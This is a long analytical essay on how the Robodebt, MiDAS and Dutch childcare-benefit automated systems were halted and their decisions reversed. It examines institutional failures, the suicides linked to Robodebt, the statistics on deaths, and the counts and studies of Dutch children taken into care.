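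Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The National Anti-Corruption Commission recounts that the department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems that recipients had run into. In April, the Ombudsman reported that the system was operating consistently with legislation and policy, and the department resumed it. It ran for another two and a half years before it was stopped a second time. The 2017 pause shows that the department always had the technical means to stop the software, and could do so within weeks of bad publicity.

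The second stop came through a 2019 Federal Court case in which Deanna Amato, a welfare recipient, challenged a debt calculated from averaged income. In September, while the case was pending, the government received advice from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, though the wording still allowed averaging alongside other evidence. Later that month it conceded Amato's case.

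The Dutch case fits the argument badly, because the risk-selection software never had authority to decide. Officials had to give up an interpretation of the law instead. For years the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, had accepted that a parent could lose the whole benefit for even a minor infringement. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of families in August 2017, and from 2018 the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported on many more. In October 2019 the court changed its case law and required the tax authority to consider whether full repayment was proportionate. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

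People sometimes confuse the Dutch childcare scandal with a separate case in which a court stopped a fraud-detection system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch court ordering the government to stop using an algorithm that had falsely predicted benefits fraud by thousands of people, followed by payments of €30,000 to wrongly accused families. The court's 2020 privacy ruling struck down a different system, SyRI, while the payments went to parents in the childcare scandal. No judge switched off the software in the childcare case, and doing so would have left the clawback rule in force.

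| | First documented warning | Halt | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Internal legal advice, late 2014 | Government announcement, November 2019 | About five years |
| MiDAS | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | Agency ends automatic findings, August 2015 | About four months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | National Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | Council of State changes its case law, October 2019 | About two years and two months |

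The intervals for Michigan and the Netherlands are minimums. Claimants probably complained to the Michigan agency before anyone sued, but the interval cannot exceed 22 months unless somebody warned the agency before the system started. Dutch parents and advocacy groups had protested well before 2017. Robodebt's interval is five years if counted from the warning by the government's own lawyers, and just under three if counted from the public criticism at the end of 2016.

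With those qualifications, the premise that governments withdrew the systems' authority is true of Australia and Michigan. It is true of the Netherlands only if "system" covers a harsh legal rule and the officials who applied it.

### The decisions already made

Stopping MiDAS left its fraud findings in force. The agency could still garnish wages and seize tax refunds based on findings the software had made before August 2015, and the settlement eighteen months later had to require it to stop. A judge had halted some collections shortly before the settlement. By then, the Detroit Free Press reported, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and it was still counting.

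The agency finished its review in August 2017. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), published by a group of construction unions, reports 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, with 85 per cent of the accusations reversed. If the reversals were spread evenly, they affected about 42,000 people, close to the 40,000 writers usually cite. About 9,400 accusations stood. Some of those people may well have committed fraud, but the agency was checking its own work, and opposition legislators complained that it had barely explained how it arrived at the refunds.

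In Australia the cancellation was broader and needed less judgement about individual cases. In May 2020, six months after the halt, the government announced that it would repay what it had collected. It eventually cancelled every demand that relied wholly or partly on averaging. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts the number of debts refunded or cancelled at 470,000 and credits this to the class action, although the government had announced the refunds before the parties settled.

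A blanket cancellation is fast because nobody has to work out what each person owed. The Australian government accepted that it would also cancel some debts that were partly correct. The Dutch authorities chose to assess parents' cases individually, and thousands of parents were still waiting after the cabinet fell in January 2021, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims*.

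Most of the wrong decisions were therefore cancelled, though late. This makes the three cases unusual. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against and found that organisations that abandoned an algorithm after using it usually left its past decisions in place. Employers did not look again at résumés that a hiring tool had rejected. In Oregon, officials dropped a tool for screening child-welfare calls but did not reopen closed investigations. Exceptions included the British exam boards that withdrew algorithmic grades and replaced them with grades based on teachers' assessments.

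Cancelling a debt is perhaps easier than reversing most decisions because the agency has a name, an amount and an account it can correct. If an employer wanted to reverse a rejection from three years ago, somebody else would already have the job.

### What the ordinary institutions did

The tribunal that hears Australian welfare appeals had the earliest formal chance to stop Robodebt. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the royal commission, summarised the commission's findings in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The tribunal began questioning averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The commission counted 424 cases in which the tribunal held that averaging was the wrong way to assess all or part of a debt.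 The government appealed none of them and kept averaging.

Shorten's language reflects that he was attacking his opponents in parliament, but the count he gave came from the commission. *Like reading your own obituary* in The Canberra Times quotes the commission as saying that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

The government benefited from not appealing. The tribunal had two tiers, and its decisions would have become public only on appeal to the second. Each time the department accepted defeat, it lost one debt, but the tribunal's reasoning stayed private. The next person to challenge an averaged debt had to make the argument again, probably without knowing that someone else had already won with it.

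Standard appeals were not enough, although they worked well for the people who brought them. Even if each of the 424 cases involved a different person, they covered only about one in a thousand of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies to Robodebt van Toorn and Carney's phrase "algorithmic grey holes", meaning spaces that are effectively beyond legal remedy. The phrase is too strong for the individual debts, since a tribunal could and did cancel them. It fits the method used to calculate them better, because for years nobody obtained a binding ruling against that method.

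Information about the rulings also got lost inside the department. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reported that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission she had not read a key 2017 decision or the 2014 legal advice. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made in a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, which does not sound impossible, although many of the 400 presumably had other jobs. The department needed someone to notice when many decisions rejected its debts for the same reason, which is a smaller task than reading every decision.

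The Ombudsman's investigation did more harm than good, because the department restarted the online system afterwards. The royal commission found that a senior official from the Department of Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017 without mentioning the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman later received that advice with an explanation that it concerned a different proposal, which had since been revised. The instructions given to the lawyers in 2014 would have shown that this explanation was false, but officials deliberately withheld them. Even a thorough investigator can clear an unlawful scheme if they rely on the agency for documents.

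The Council of State failed in a different way. It knew about the clawback rule because its own judges applied it, and it allowed the practice until ending it in 2019. DutchNews.nl reports that the court apologised for taking a strict line "for too long". It also reports a harsher comment from the chairman of the Dutch privacy regulator, who said the judges had apparently never noticed that the cases largely concerned people with dual nationality.

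The press and public criticism probably helped everywhere, but more slowly than the argument implies. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the government persisted with the scheme for almost three years after the heavy criticism of 2016. The royal commission began in 2022, after a change of government, when the scheme had already ended.

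Courts and other outside critics have helped end automated systems elsewhere. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 systems that authorities in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused or cancelled. Legal action contributed in 19 cases, critical media investigations in 24 and protest or criticism from civil society in 26. The most common factor was an agency's own doubt about whether the system worked, in 31 cases. Most cases had several causes, so these counts overlap and don't show which cause was decisive.

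Litigation is also slow and expensive. Johnson and colleagues found that ending a system through a court or regulator always took much longer than ending it voluntarily, often years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours, and over US$40,000 on experts, to reach a settlement. Few people with a disputed welfare debt could pay for that themselves.

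Ordinary institutions did end the schemes, but only after years of failing to. The bodies designed to be cheap and accessible, such as the tribunal and the Ombudsman, did not stop Robodebt. A litigant eventually stopped it by going to a court that could bind the government, with a case the government expected to lose.

Australia has tried to improve the weaker institutions. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions and that departments be obliged to do their best to assist the Ombudsman. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said in 2026 that the government had implemented the changes to the budget process and to departments' dealings with the Ombudsman. That same month, a member of parliament was still asking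 for a legal framework for automated decisions (Chaney 2026, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*). If these reforms work, the next Robodebt could end sooner than the past record suggests.

### The failures that nobody counts

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal became standard examples partly because they ended. A sample made up only of failures that governments reversed will have a reversal rate of 100 per cent, whatever the rate among all failures. The three cases can show that reversal is possible, but showing that it is likely would require a sample of failing systems chosen without regard to how they turned out.

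No such list exists. Redden and colleagues found that most government bodies they studied published no register of the automated systems they used, and that the public often learned of a system only when journalists reported on it. Their 61 cases were selected because they were cancellations. Nearly half did not reverse anything already in regular use, since 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, and 12 involved systems that got no further than development or testing.

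Johnson and colleagues' sample is more informative because it includes campaigns that failed. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms and were still using the other 16. Even this sample overstates the chances of reversal, because the researchers counted a widely sold product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it, and they chose cases with plenty of public documentation.

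Suppose, purely for illustration, that 24 out of 40 were the true rate among failures that somebody had noticed, and that U further failures had gone unnoticed and were still running. The rate among all failures would be:

24 ÷ (40 + U)

The rate is 60 per cent if U is zero, 30 per cent if U is 40, and 10 per cent if U is 200. Nobody knows U, so we can't rule out a rate close to zero from the noticed cases alone.

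U is probably larger for some kinds of decision than for others. A person who gets a letter demanding A$6,435 knows about the demand and may know that it is wrong, but someone whom an algorithm ranks just below the cut-off for help may never find out that there was a ranking. Johnson and colleagues mention Takaful, an algorithm that allocates cash assistance in Jordan and was still in use when they wrote. Officials would not disclose the indicators of poverty it used, so it is hard for a rejected family to tell whether its rejection was wrong. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch tax authority all sent bills, which gave the people who received them a reason to complain.

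Detecting a problem is not always enough to get a system changed either. Dedyaev describes a fraud-detection system in New York's unemployment insurance programme. The state comptroller's audit criticised it and found that the agency could not document its claim to have prevented US$36 billion of fraud. The comptroller had no power to enforce the findings, a bill passed only one chamber of the legislature, and the system stayed in use. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool that scores child-welfare reports has not changed in any of the features Dedyaev tracked, despite nine years of outside evaluations, press investigation and federal scrutiny.

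The systems that survive are not necessarily failures. The officials who kept the Allegheny tool may believe, perhaps rightly, that it helps more children than it harms. But disagreement about which systems count as failures makes it harder to say what share of failures get reversed. Dedyaev also acknowledges that his document-based method favours cases that led to open conflict and can miss those that did not.

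### What these agencies still had to fall back on

Even a fair sample of welfare systems would be a doubtful guide to other delegations, because these agencies could return to an earlier way of working. The Australian department had investigated mismatches by hand until 2015, still employed people who could do it, and had records showing which debts relied on averaging. Michigan had the files for 62,784 cases and staff who could reopen them. An agency that had dismissed its investigators a decade earlier, or whose system kept no usable record of its reasons, could have no other way to do the job after switching off the software.

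Reversing these systems depended on the law as much as on the staff. Robodebt was unlawful because the statute still tied each payment to what a person earned in that fortnight. If parliament had amended it to permit averaging, the arithmetic would have been just as wrong for someone with irregular work, but Amato would have had a much weaker case. Dedyaev gives a milder example from Illinois, where an algorithm assigns people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for those on low incomes, to a health plan. Someone who does not choose a plan gets the assigned one, and after ninety days the choice is fixed. A court asked to undo such an assignment would find that state law authorises the algorithm to make it.

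The schemes were also easy to understand. Robodebt's central step was a division by 26, which anyone could check, and a tribunal member could compare it with the statute and see that the two did not match. MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding, which a judge can assess without knowing anything about software. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that many algorithmic systems are opaque and resist the inspection that oversight assumes is possible. It adds that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system provides it.

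Opacity is probably less of an obstacle to stopping a system than to cancelling its decisions. An agency can turn off software that nobody understands. Johnson and colleagues cite a chatbot for people with eating disorders that its owner withdrew soon after users posted its harmful advice, without anyone having to explain how the model worked. Finding the wrong decisions among thousands is harder when nobody can say what rule produced them. The Australian government could cancel every averaged debt because it knew exactly what was wrong with them.

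But the simplicity of the rules also makes the record look worse. Government lawyers identified the legal problem with Robodebt from a description of the method before the scheme started, and the government took about five years to act on it. Simple rules removed one obstacle to reversal, but the two that mattered most remained. Officials did not want to stop, and nobody with power over them knew enough to insist that they stop.

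### Whether stopping the system is what counts

A defender of the argument can accept most of this and still reply that stopping the systems is what ended the wrongful decisions. MiDAS was producing nearly 3,000 fraud findings a month, and if nobody could have stopped it, it would have continued to do so for as long as the state paid benefits. On this view, the delays and lost years are reasons to reverse systems faster, but they do not show that reversal is worth little.

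This is a good reply, and it is right about future victims. Someone who would have received a false debt in December 2019 benefited greatly from the halt in November. But the comparison with an unstoppable system is generous, because that is the worst alternative and almost anything looks acceptable beside it. If the government had followed the advice of the Department of Social Services' lawyers in 2014, Robodebt would never have sent anyone an averaged debt. If it had left the online system off after January 2017, many later victims would probably not have received one. The eventual halt is a much smaller achievement when compared with those alternatives.

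The argument therefore supports only a conclusion about administration. An agency can take a function back from software if it has kept its staff, its records and a law that does not depend on the software. It can probably also cancel most of the decisions once a court or its own leaders force it to. This conclusion is useful because it was not obvious that governments would write off so many debts they had spent years defending.

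None of the four premises covers what happened to the people affected, so the conclusion can't either. Michigan Building Trades reported that when the state announced its refunds in August 2017, Democrats in the state legislature said many accused families had missed rent or car payments, gone bankrupt or lost their homes to foreclosure. The Democrats were in opposition, and the article gives no count. But the refunds came two years after the last automatic finding, and few landlords or mortgage lenders will wait that long.

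## Suicides linked to Robodebt debts

The royal commission connected at least three suicides with Robodebt and was confident that there had been others. The mothers of two of those who died, Rhys Cauzzo, 28, and Jarrad Madgwick, 22, gave evidence. Refunding or cancelling debts could not undo their deaths, which are the clearest exception to the claim that Robodebt proved reversible. However, the exact part the scheme played in any one death is hard to establish. Anyone in Australia who finds this subject distressing can call Lifeline on 13 11 14 at any hour.

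### The deaths the commission described

Rhys Cauzzo's debt was more than A$17,000. His mother, Jennifer Miller, told the commission that she first learned of it in mid-2016. The Deniliquin Pastoral Times reported her saying that the debt had worsened his existing mental health conditions, and that he was very distraught when he rang her about it and told her he felt suicidal. She did not know how much pressure he was under. A private collection company began to pursue him about ten weeks before he died in January 2017. The New Daily (2023) reports that the commission counted six letters and 13 phone calls from the company in the weeks before his death, as well as text messages. The government later refunded the debt and reduced it to zero.

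The department could put a "vulnerability indicator" on a person's file to show that they might need extra support, and the Robodebt Royal Commission found that Cauzzo's file should have had one. In September 2015 the department had learned that he had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, an indicator might have prevented him from receiving the debts. The commission later recommended that these indicators should never expire automatically and that staff should contact the person before removing one.

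Jarrad Madgwick died in 2019. He had applied for Newstart, the unemployment benefit of the time, and the Shepparton News reports that Centrelink rejected the application after he accidentally supplied the wrong document. Centrelink also told him that he owed money from earlier years on the benefit, a debt that Riotact puts at just under A$2,000. His mother, Kathleen Madgwick, said he was very distressed and believed he would not be paid because of the debt, and that his dealings with Centrelink had made his mental health worse. His debt was less than an eighth of Cauzzo's, so the size of a debt is probably a poor guide to the harm it can do.

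The third person had received a discrepancy letter in 2017. According to a summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the death "appears to have resulted from" that letter. The BBC is slightly firmer and attributes all three suicides to the policy. Discrepancy letters concerned income mismatches and were sent before any debt was raised, so an assessment of the scheme's harm based on the cancelled debts could miss this death.

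The commission gave no total for suicides linked to Robodebt debts. Services Australia could not provide one, and the commission conceded that it was difficult to see how anyone could gather the information reliably. Other witnesses told the commission that the stress of a debt demand had led them to consider suicide. In 2020, Rachel Siewert, then a senator, said that at least five families believed a debt notice had contributed to a relative's suicide, according to McCutchan's fact-check for RMIT University, *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*. Some of those families may be the ones the commission heard from, so the two counts cannot be added.

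### Why each death led to a review of one file

The commission accepted that each death might have prompted an internal review of that person's case, but none of the deaths led either department to review how the scheme raised debts.

Cauzzo's case shows how narrow such a review could be. After the press reported his death, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, ordered an investigation. The New Daily (2023) quotes an email in which Tudge's adviser requested the work and already described its conclusion. The minister's office wanted to add a line to a letter saying that he had investigated and "is confident the department has done everything correctly".

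Officials then examined whether staff had followed procedure, but the commission called this review superficial. They did not identify the missing vulnerability indicator, although their report recorded what Cauzzo had told the department in 2015. Tudge wrote to Miller that the department had acted appropriately apart from some "minor" administrative errors. The commission also criticised an exchange between Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department, and her deputy Malisa Golightly, finding that the two were mainly concerned with distancing Cauzzo's death from the online debt system and working on "a narrative".

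Even an honest case review might have missed the main problem. A reviewer who checks a file against the department's rules looks for departures from them, and averaging was one of the rules. Staff could follow every step correctly and still pursue someone for money they did not owe.

The government already held evidence on how often averaging gave the wrong answer and whether it was lawful, both of which a review of the scheme would have had to examine. In 2014 the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95 per cent differed, although that figure does not show by how much. The lawyers' warning about averaging dates from the same year.

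By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor. The commission found that he nonetheless failed to order a comprehensive review, or to consider whether the scheme was so harmful to vulnerable people that it should end. (The official transcript that Shorten published, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, reverses this finding by saying that Tudge "vowed to undertake" a review, when the commission found that he "failed" to.) The commission accepted that Tudge felt bound by Cabinet's decision to run the scheme, but pointed out that he could still have investigated its problems and taken them to a more senior minister.

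Two suicides among hundreds of thousands of people do not show that a scheme is dangerous, because some would occur in any group that large. Tudge still had good reason to seek a review, which requires much less evidence than a finding that the scheme was dangerous. The families had described how the debts affected their relatives, a review would have cost little, and the possible loss was permanent.

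The scheme ran for another 28 months, during which Jarrad Madgwick learned of his debt. If a review in 2017 had ended the scheme, he would probably never have received the debt, though nobody can know whether he would still be alive.

### What "linked to" can mean

Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, which covers the release of the commission's once-secret final chapter, describes Robodebt as "linked to a number of suicides". This phrase is common in reporting on the scheme and can mean any of four claims of very different strength: that the debt came before the death, that it contributed to the death, that the person would not have died without it, or that it was the only cause.

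The department counted 812 people who received a debt notice under the scheme and later died. The figure is almost no help in judging the scheme's effect, because it covers deaths from any cause, such as cancer.

The evidence supports the claim that the scheme contributed to the deaths of Cauzzo and Madgwick. Miller described what her son had told her, and the collectors' contacts are consistent with the pressure she described. Kathleen Madgwick saw her son's distress herself. Bereaved parents may look for a reason and remember events in light of it, so their testimony alone would be weaker evidence. But the commission could also examine the department's records, and it concluded that people had taken their lives "because of the despair the Scheme caused them". For the third death, the commission used the word "appears", which suggests it was a little less sure.

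It is much harder to show that a person would have lived without the debt. Cauzzo was already at risk, having reported suicidal thoughts before the debt. This makes it less certain that he would have been safe without it, but more likely that months of pressure over money did him serious harm. Madgwick was dealing with a rejected application as well as a debt, and no evidence can separate their effects. The commission sometimes comes close to saying that people would have lived without the debt, but the public evidence does not establish this for any of the three.

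The test, which counts something as a cause only if the loss would not have happened without it, is also too strict in some cases. Suppose two fires meet and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the test, neither fire caused the loss, because the house would still have burned if either one had been absent. That result is absurd. Two pressures on one person can combine in the same way, and an agency responsible for both could use the test to excuse each in turn.

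Nobody has shown that Robodebt was the sole cause of a suicide. Such proof would be unreasonable to expect because suicide usually has several causes, including illness, isolation and money trouble. The mothers described sons who were already struggling.

The phrase "linked to" is ambiguous, so critics can use it and leave readers to assume that the scheme alone killed people, while defenders can refute that assumption and appear to have refuted the weaker claims too. Asked in the Senate about deaths over Robodebt, Campbell, who by 2020 was running the Department of Social Services, said "We do not accept" that there had been any. SBS reports that at the same hearing she apologised for the "hurt and harm" to one family and said she was sorry for any death. The evidence does not contradict her denial if she meant that Robodebt was not the sole cause of any death, but the commission later found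 that the scheme had contributed to at least one.

The evidence from Michigan is weaker. A lawyer alleged at least one suicide connected with MiDAS's false accusations, whereas the Australian findings come from an inquiry that could compel witnesses and obtain documents. The allegation is plausible, since being accused of fraud and ordered to pay several times the disputed sum is at least as frightening as a Robodebt letter.

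### Why 2,030 is not a death toll

In 2018 the department told Siewert that 2,030 people had died after receiving a letter asking them to explain a mismatch in their income. It had sent 925,000 of these letters between July 2016 and October 2018, and it did not record why the recipients died. The total includes the 812 people with debt notices and 663 people whom the department had classed as vulnerable, for instance because of homelessness, domestic violence or mental illness. Many social media posts say that Robodebt killed 2,030 people, a number McCutchan traced to the department's answer to Siewert.

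Jane Pirkis, who directs the Centre for Mental Health at the University of Melbourne, told McCutchan that Australia had about 6,500 suicides in that period. If all 2,030 deaths had been suicides caused by Robodebt, the scheme would have accounted for nearly a third of that total, which she thought unlikely. She did not doubt that it had led to some suicides, but she knew of no statistical analysis of the question.

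Such an analysis would compare the deaths that happened with those that would have happened anyway:

excess deaths = observed deaths − (death rate of comparable people × person-years)

A person-year is one person observed for one year. If each letter went to a different person and the department sent them at a steady pace over the 28 months, recipients were observed for an average of 14 months after their letter, or about 1.08 million person-years in total. The number of excess deaths depends on the death rate among similar people who received no letter, and two invented rates show that a small difference can change the result. At 1.5 deaths per thousand people a year, about 1,620 deaths would have happened anyway, leaving an excess of about 410. At 2 per thousand, the expected number is about 2,160, which is more than the number who died, so there is no excess.

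Counting only suicides would be better, but chance could still obscure an effect. Australia had about 25 million people, so if the letters had no effect and recipients were at average risk, roughly 120 of them would have died by suicide after receiving one. That count would vary by about 11 either way through chance. If the scheme raised the risk of suicide by a tenth, it would cause about 12 more deaths, which researchers could easily mistake for chance variation. A study that found no clear excess would therefore not show that the three known deaths were the only ones.

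To attempt an estimate, researchers would need the date of every letter and debt, matched to official records of when and why people died. They would also need a comparison group, preferably people with similar mismatches whose letters came later, provided the order of the letters was unrelated to their health. The general population would be unsuitable because people often claim benefits during an illness or after losing a job. The department also suspended averaging for unfinished reviews between February and August 2017, which might allow another comparison.

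The commission was probably right that nobody could compile a reliable list of the people who died because of Robodebt. Estimating the total number of deaths seems more feasible, although the estimate would not identify the individuals.

### Whether a contributing cause is enough

It may seem unfair to count a suicide against the scheme, because suicide has many causes. Cauzzo was ill before the department contacted him, and the officials who designed the letters did not intend anyone to die. If the scheme is responsible, a landlord, an employer or a former partner could be too, and soon no one could send a difficult letter.

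This objection is strongest when deciding whether to punish a particular official for a particular death, which would require evidence of what the official knew and could have foreseen. Judging a scheme requires comparing how people fared with it to how they would have fared without it. Suppose a scheme sends false debts to 433,000 people and raises each one's risk of suicide by one in 100,000. About four more people will die, but it may be impossible to prove that the debt made the difference for any of them, in which case counting only proven cases would give a total of zero.

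The commission noted that people turn to social security during illness, homelessness, family violence and other crises. An agency that demands money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients will reach many who are already struggling to cope, and the department's own files identified some of them. Their vulnerability made harm easier to foresee, so the department should have been more cautious.

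A scheme's contribution to a harm still has to be more than trivial to count, and a scheme that contributes to harm may still be justified. For example, a government may be justified in sending a letter about a genuine overpayment that could distress someone who is ill, if it takes care in how it does so. Robodebt had much less to justify its harms. The debts were unlawful, and the commission estimated that the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved, including the cost of winding it back.

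### Why death is the limiting case

An official can make the loss of a home look recoverable by allowing more money or time for the repair. Rhys Cauzzo's death is irreversible whatever the limits on money and time, and whoever sets them.

Refunding his debt fully reversed the decision, but he had already died and could not benefit from it.

Some philosophers would say that a person's interest in their good name may outlast their life. If so, official confirmation that he had not owed the money benefited him, though it could not restore his life. That would be a reason to correct the record even when nobody is left to collect a refund.

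Such a correction can also benefit the living. Miller told the commission that seeing all the department's information had been "both heartbreaking, but also vindicating".

Cauzzo died about ten weeks after the collection company first approached him. The government announced its refunds more than three years after his death, when a reversal could no longer help Cauzzo himself.

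## Dutch children taken into care

Taking a child into care can look fully reversible, unlike a death, because a court can end the placement and the child can go home. The Dutch authorities used this measure, called out-of-home placement, on thousands of children whose parents the tax authority had wronged. Some children left home by court order and others with their parents' formal consent. How often the scandal was the reason is disputed, and the findings of the two main investigations seem to contradict each other.

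Politicians paid little attention to these children until after the cabinet had resigned. In June 2020 the newspaper *De Telegraaf* reported on Janet, a divorced mother from The Hague who had to repay €40,000 within two years. She became depressed, the authorities placed her 13-year-old son elsewhere, and she had no contact with him for four months. The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, known as the Hamer Commission after its chair, Mariëtte Hamer, reports that nobody in parliament asked about the article. In September 2021 a columnist in *de Volkskrant* wrote about another mother and suggested that hundreds of children might be affected. The minister then asked Statistics Netherlands (CBS) to count them. CBS published a figure two years after the Council of State changed its case law on clawbacks.

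### How many children

CBS first counted 1,115 children, then 1,675, then 2,090. The last figure is 3.1 per cent of the roughly 68,000 children of recognised victims. The third count covers 90 months, a quarter more than the 72 in the first, but includes 87 per cent more children. Much of the rise probably came from newly recognised victims, since CBS counted children only after the government had recognised their parent as a victim. The increases therefore do not mean that courts were removing children faster.

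The justice ministry later arrived at a much higher figure of 3,532 children, belonging to 1,841 parents.

| Count | Children | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS, October 2021 | 1,115 | 2015 to 2020 | Children with both a court-imposed protection order and youth care away from home |
| CBS, May 2022 | 1,675 | 2015 to 2021 | The same |
| CBS, third count | 2,090 | January 2015 to June 2022 | The same |
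| Justice ministry, December 2024 | 3,532 | No dates recorded | Children for whom a court authorised a placement |

CBS had no complete register of placements, so it inferred them from two other records. *Bijlagen Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the annexes to the report of the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, includes an official account of how the ministry compiled its list of children. In September 2023, under a temporary law, officials began matching the names of recognised victims' children with lists from the courts and the Child Protection Board, which investigates serious concerns about a child's home. The courts had centrally recorded requests for placement but not the judges' rulings, so staff had to check case files to see which requests had been granted. The first round of matching identified 3,103 children.

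Both methods rely on court orders, so they miss children whose parents agreed to a placement. Parents often did not agree freely. Parents and children told the Hamer Commission that some care workers had threatened to seek a compulsory measure if the family did not cooperate. Other parents agreed because their housing had become so poor that they hoped the child would be better off elsewhere. The commission doubts that existing records can be used to determine how often this happened.

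The ministry's list also doesn't record when the child left home or when the tax authority first wronged the parent. Without those dates, nobody can tell which came first. If a court placed a boy in care in 2009 and his mother received her first wrongful demand in 2012, he would be on the list even though the demand cannot have caused his placement. The commission met a few families in which the child had left before the first demand. The list also includes children who went to live with their other parent or with relatives, and the data do not distinguish them from children in foster care or institutions.

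The figures leave out some placements in these families, but they may well still be higher than the number of placements that the scandal caused. The commission suspects that the number connected with the scandal is much larger than anyone knows, and it could be right if parents agreed to many placements under pressure. But an unknown share of the 3,532 had nothing to do with the scandal, so the true number could also be smaller.

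### Comparing wronged families with similar ones

CBS's *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022) is the most careful attempt to measure the scandal's effect. The Justice Inspectorate (Inspectie JenV), which supervises youth protection, had asked whether wronged families faced more child protection orders as a result. Under such an order, a court either puts the family under supervision while the parents continue raising the child, or transfers parental authority to a guardian. The study covers all such orders because the data did not allow a separate analysis of out-of-home placements.

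A simple comparison of wronged families with everyone else on childcare benefit would have been misleading. In the year before the tax authority wronged them, about 3 per cent of these families had a child under an order, compared with less than 1 per cent of the others. They were also much poorer, with 44 per cent in the lowest fifth of household incomes, compared with 11 per cent of the others. About half were single-parent families. Families in these circumstances face more orders whatever the tax authority does.

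CBS therefore looked for the closest counterpart of each wronged family among about 1.26 million households that had received the benefit in the same years. It first estimated a propensity score, which is the probability that a family with certain characteristics would be among the wronged:

e(x) = P(wronged | x)

Here x stands for ten characteristics recorded before the wrongful decision, such as income, education, single parenthood, unpaid health insurance premiums and the parent's age when the first child was born. The statisticians paired each of 4,100 wronged families with the unaffected family whose score was nearest, choosing only among families with the same origin, number of children and starting year. They required an exact match for origin because it was the best predictor of whom the tax authority would wrong. Among the wronged claimants, 29 per cent were born in the Netherlands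 to two Dutch-born parents, compared with 78 per cent of other claimants.

Matching makes two groups alike only in the things the researchers can measure. To allow for stable differences that remained, CBS also compared how each group changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (wronged after − wronged before) − (matched after − matched before)

"Before" is the year preceding the wrongful decision, and "after" is the three years following the year of the decision. The share of wronged families with an order went from about 2.6 per cent to 4.0 per cent, and the share of matched families from 2.7 per cent to 4.0 per cent. The rise in both groups mostly reflects the longer second period, since a court has more time to impose an order in three years than in one. In percentage points, the effect is:

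(4.0 − 2.6) − (4.0 − 2.7) = 0.1

The standard error, a measure of how far chance could have shifted the estimate, was 0.6 points, so an effect this small is indistinguishable from zero. The statisticians also looked separately at low-income families, single parents and families of non-Dutch origin, and found no effect in any of them.

Inspectie JenV (2022) presented the findings to the minister in a letter, the first of two planned reports. It noted that wronged families faced orders about four times as often as most families on the benefit (4 per cent against 1 per cent). This comparison does not show the scandal's effect well, because a similar gap existed beforehand.

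### From "does not raise the chance" to "no evidence found"

In a heading in its summary, CBS stated that being wronged "does not raise the chance" of a protection order. Inspectie JenV told the minister in its letter that the analyses demonstrated this. On 30 January 2023, CBS corrected three headings, one in the report and two in its press release, to say that it had found no evidence that being wronged had led, on average, to more orders. Inspectie JenV adopted this wording in an addendum. Neither body changed its analysis or its other conclusions.

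The correction matters because the original heading would have led readers to think that the statisticians had ruled out an effect as large as 1.3 points, and they had not. With a standard error of 0.6 points, the data are reasonably compatible with effects from about one point below zero to 1.3 points above it. Some 164 of the 4,100 wronged families, or 4 per cent, had an order in the three years afterwards. An effect of 1.3 points would account for about 53 of them, nearly a third.

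CBS reported several other limits. It did not know how much each parent owed, so a family facing a demand for €1,500 counted the same as one facing €50,000. It also had no record of whether or when the tax authority had collected the money. More than 25,000 people were registered as victims by July 2022, but only about 7,500 had been through the full examination that produced the starting date the study needed for each family. Restricting the study to 2012–2018, and to families with suitable records, left 4,100.

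The design could have hidden an effect in other ways. If the scandal turned supervision at home into a placement, the figures would not show it, because the family had an order in either case. Three years may also be too short, because a debt can take longer to break up a household. The matched families had simply not been registered as victims by July 2022. The researchers had picked them for their resemblance to victims, so a few may have been victims who had not yet come forward.

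The starting dates are a more serious worry, because a before-and-after comparison is only as reliable as the date that divides the two periods. CBS used the date of the first correction in the tax authority's records that later proved wrongful, and in 2022 it called this the best indication available. In January 2025 it refused to give the Hamer Commission data on affected families. In its letter, which Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen reproduces in the annexes, CBS explained that no data existed from which it could derive a reliable starting date, and that it could not put together a suitable comparison group.

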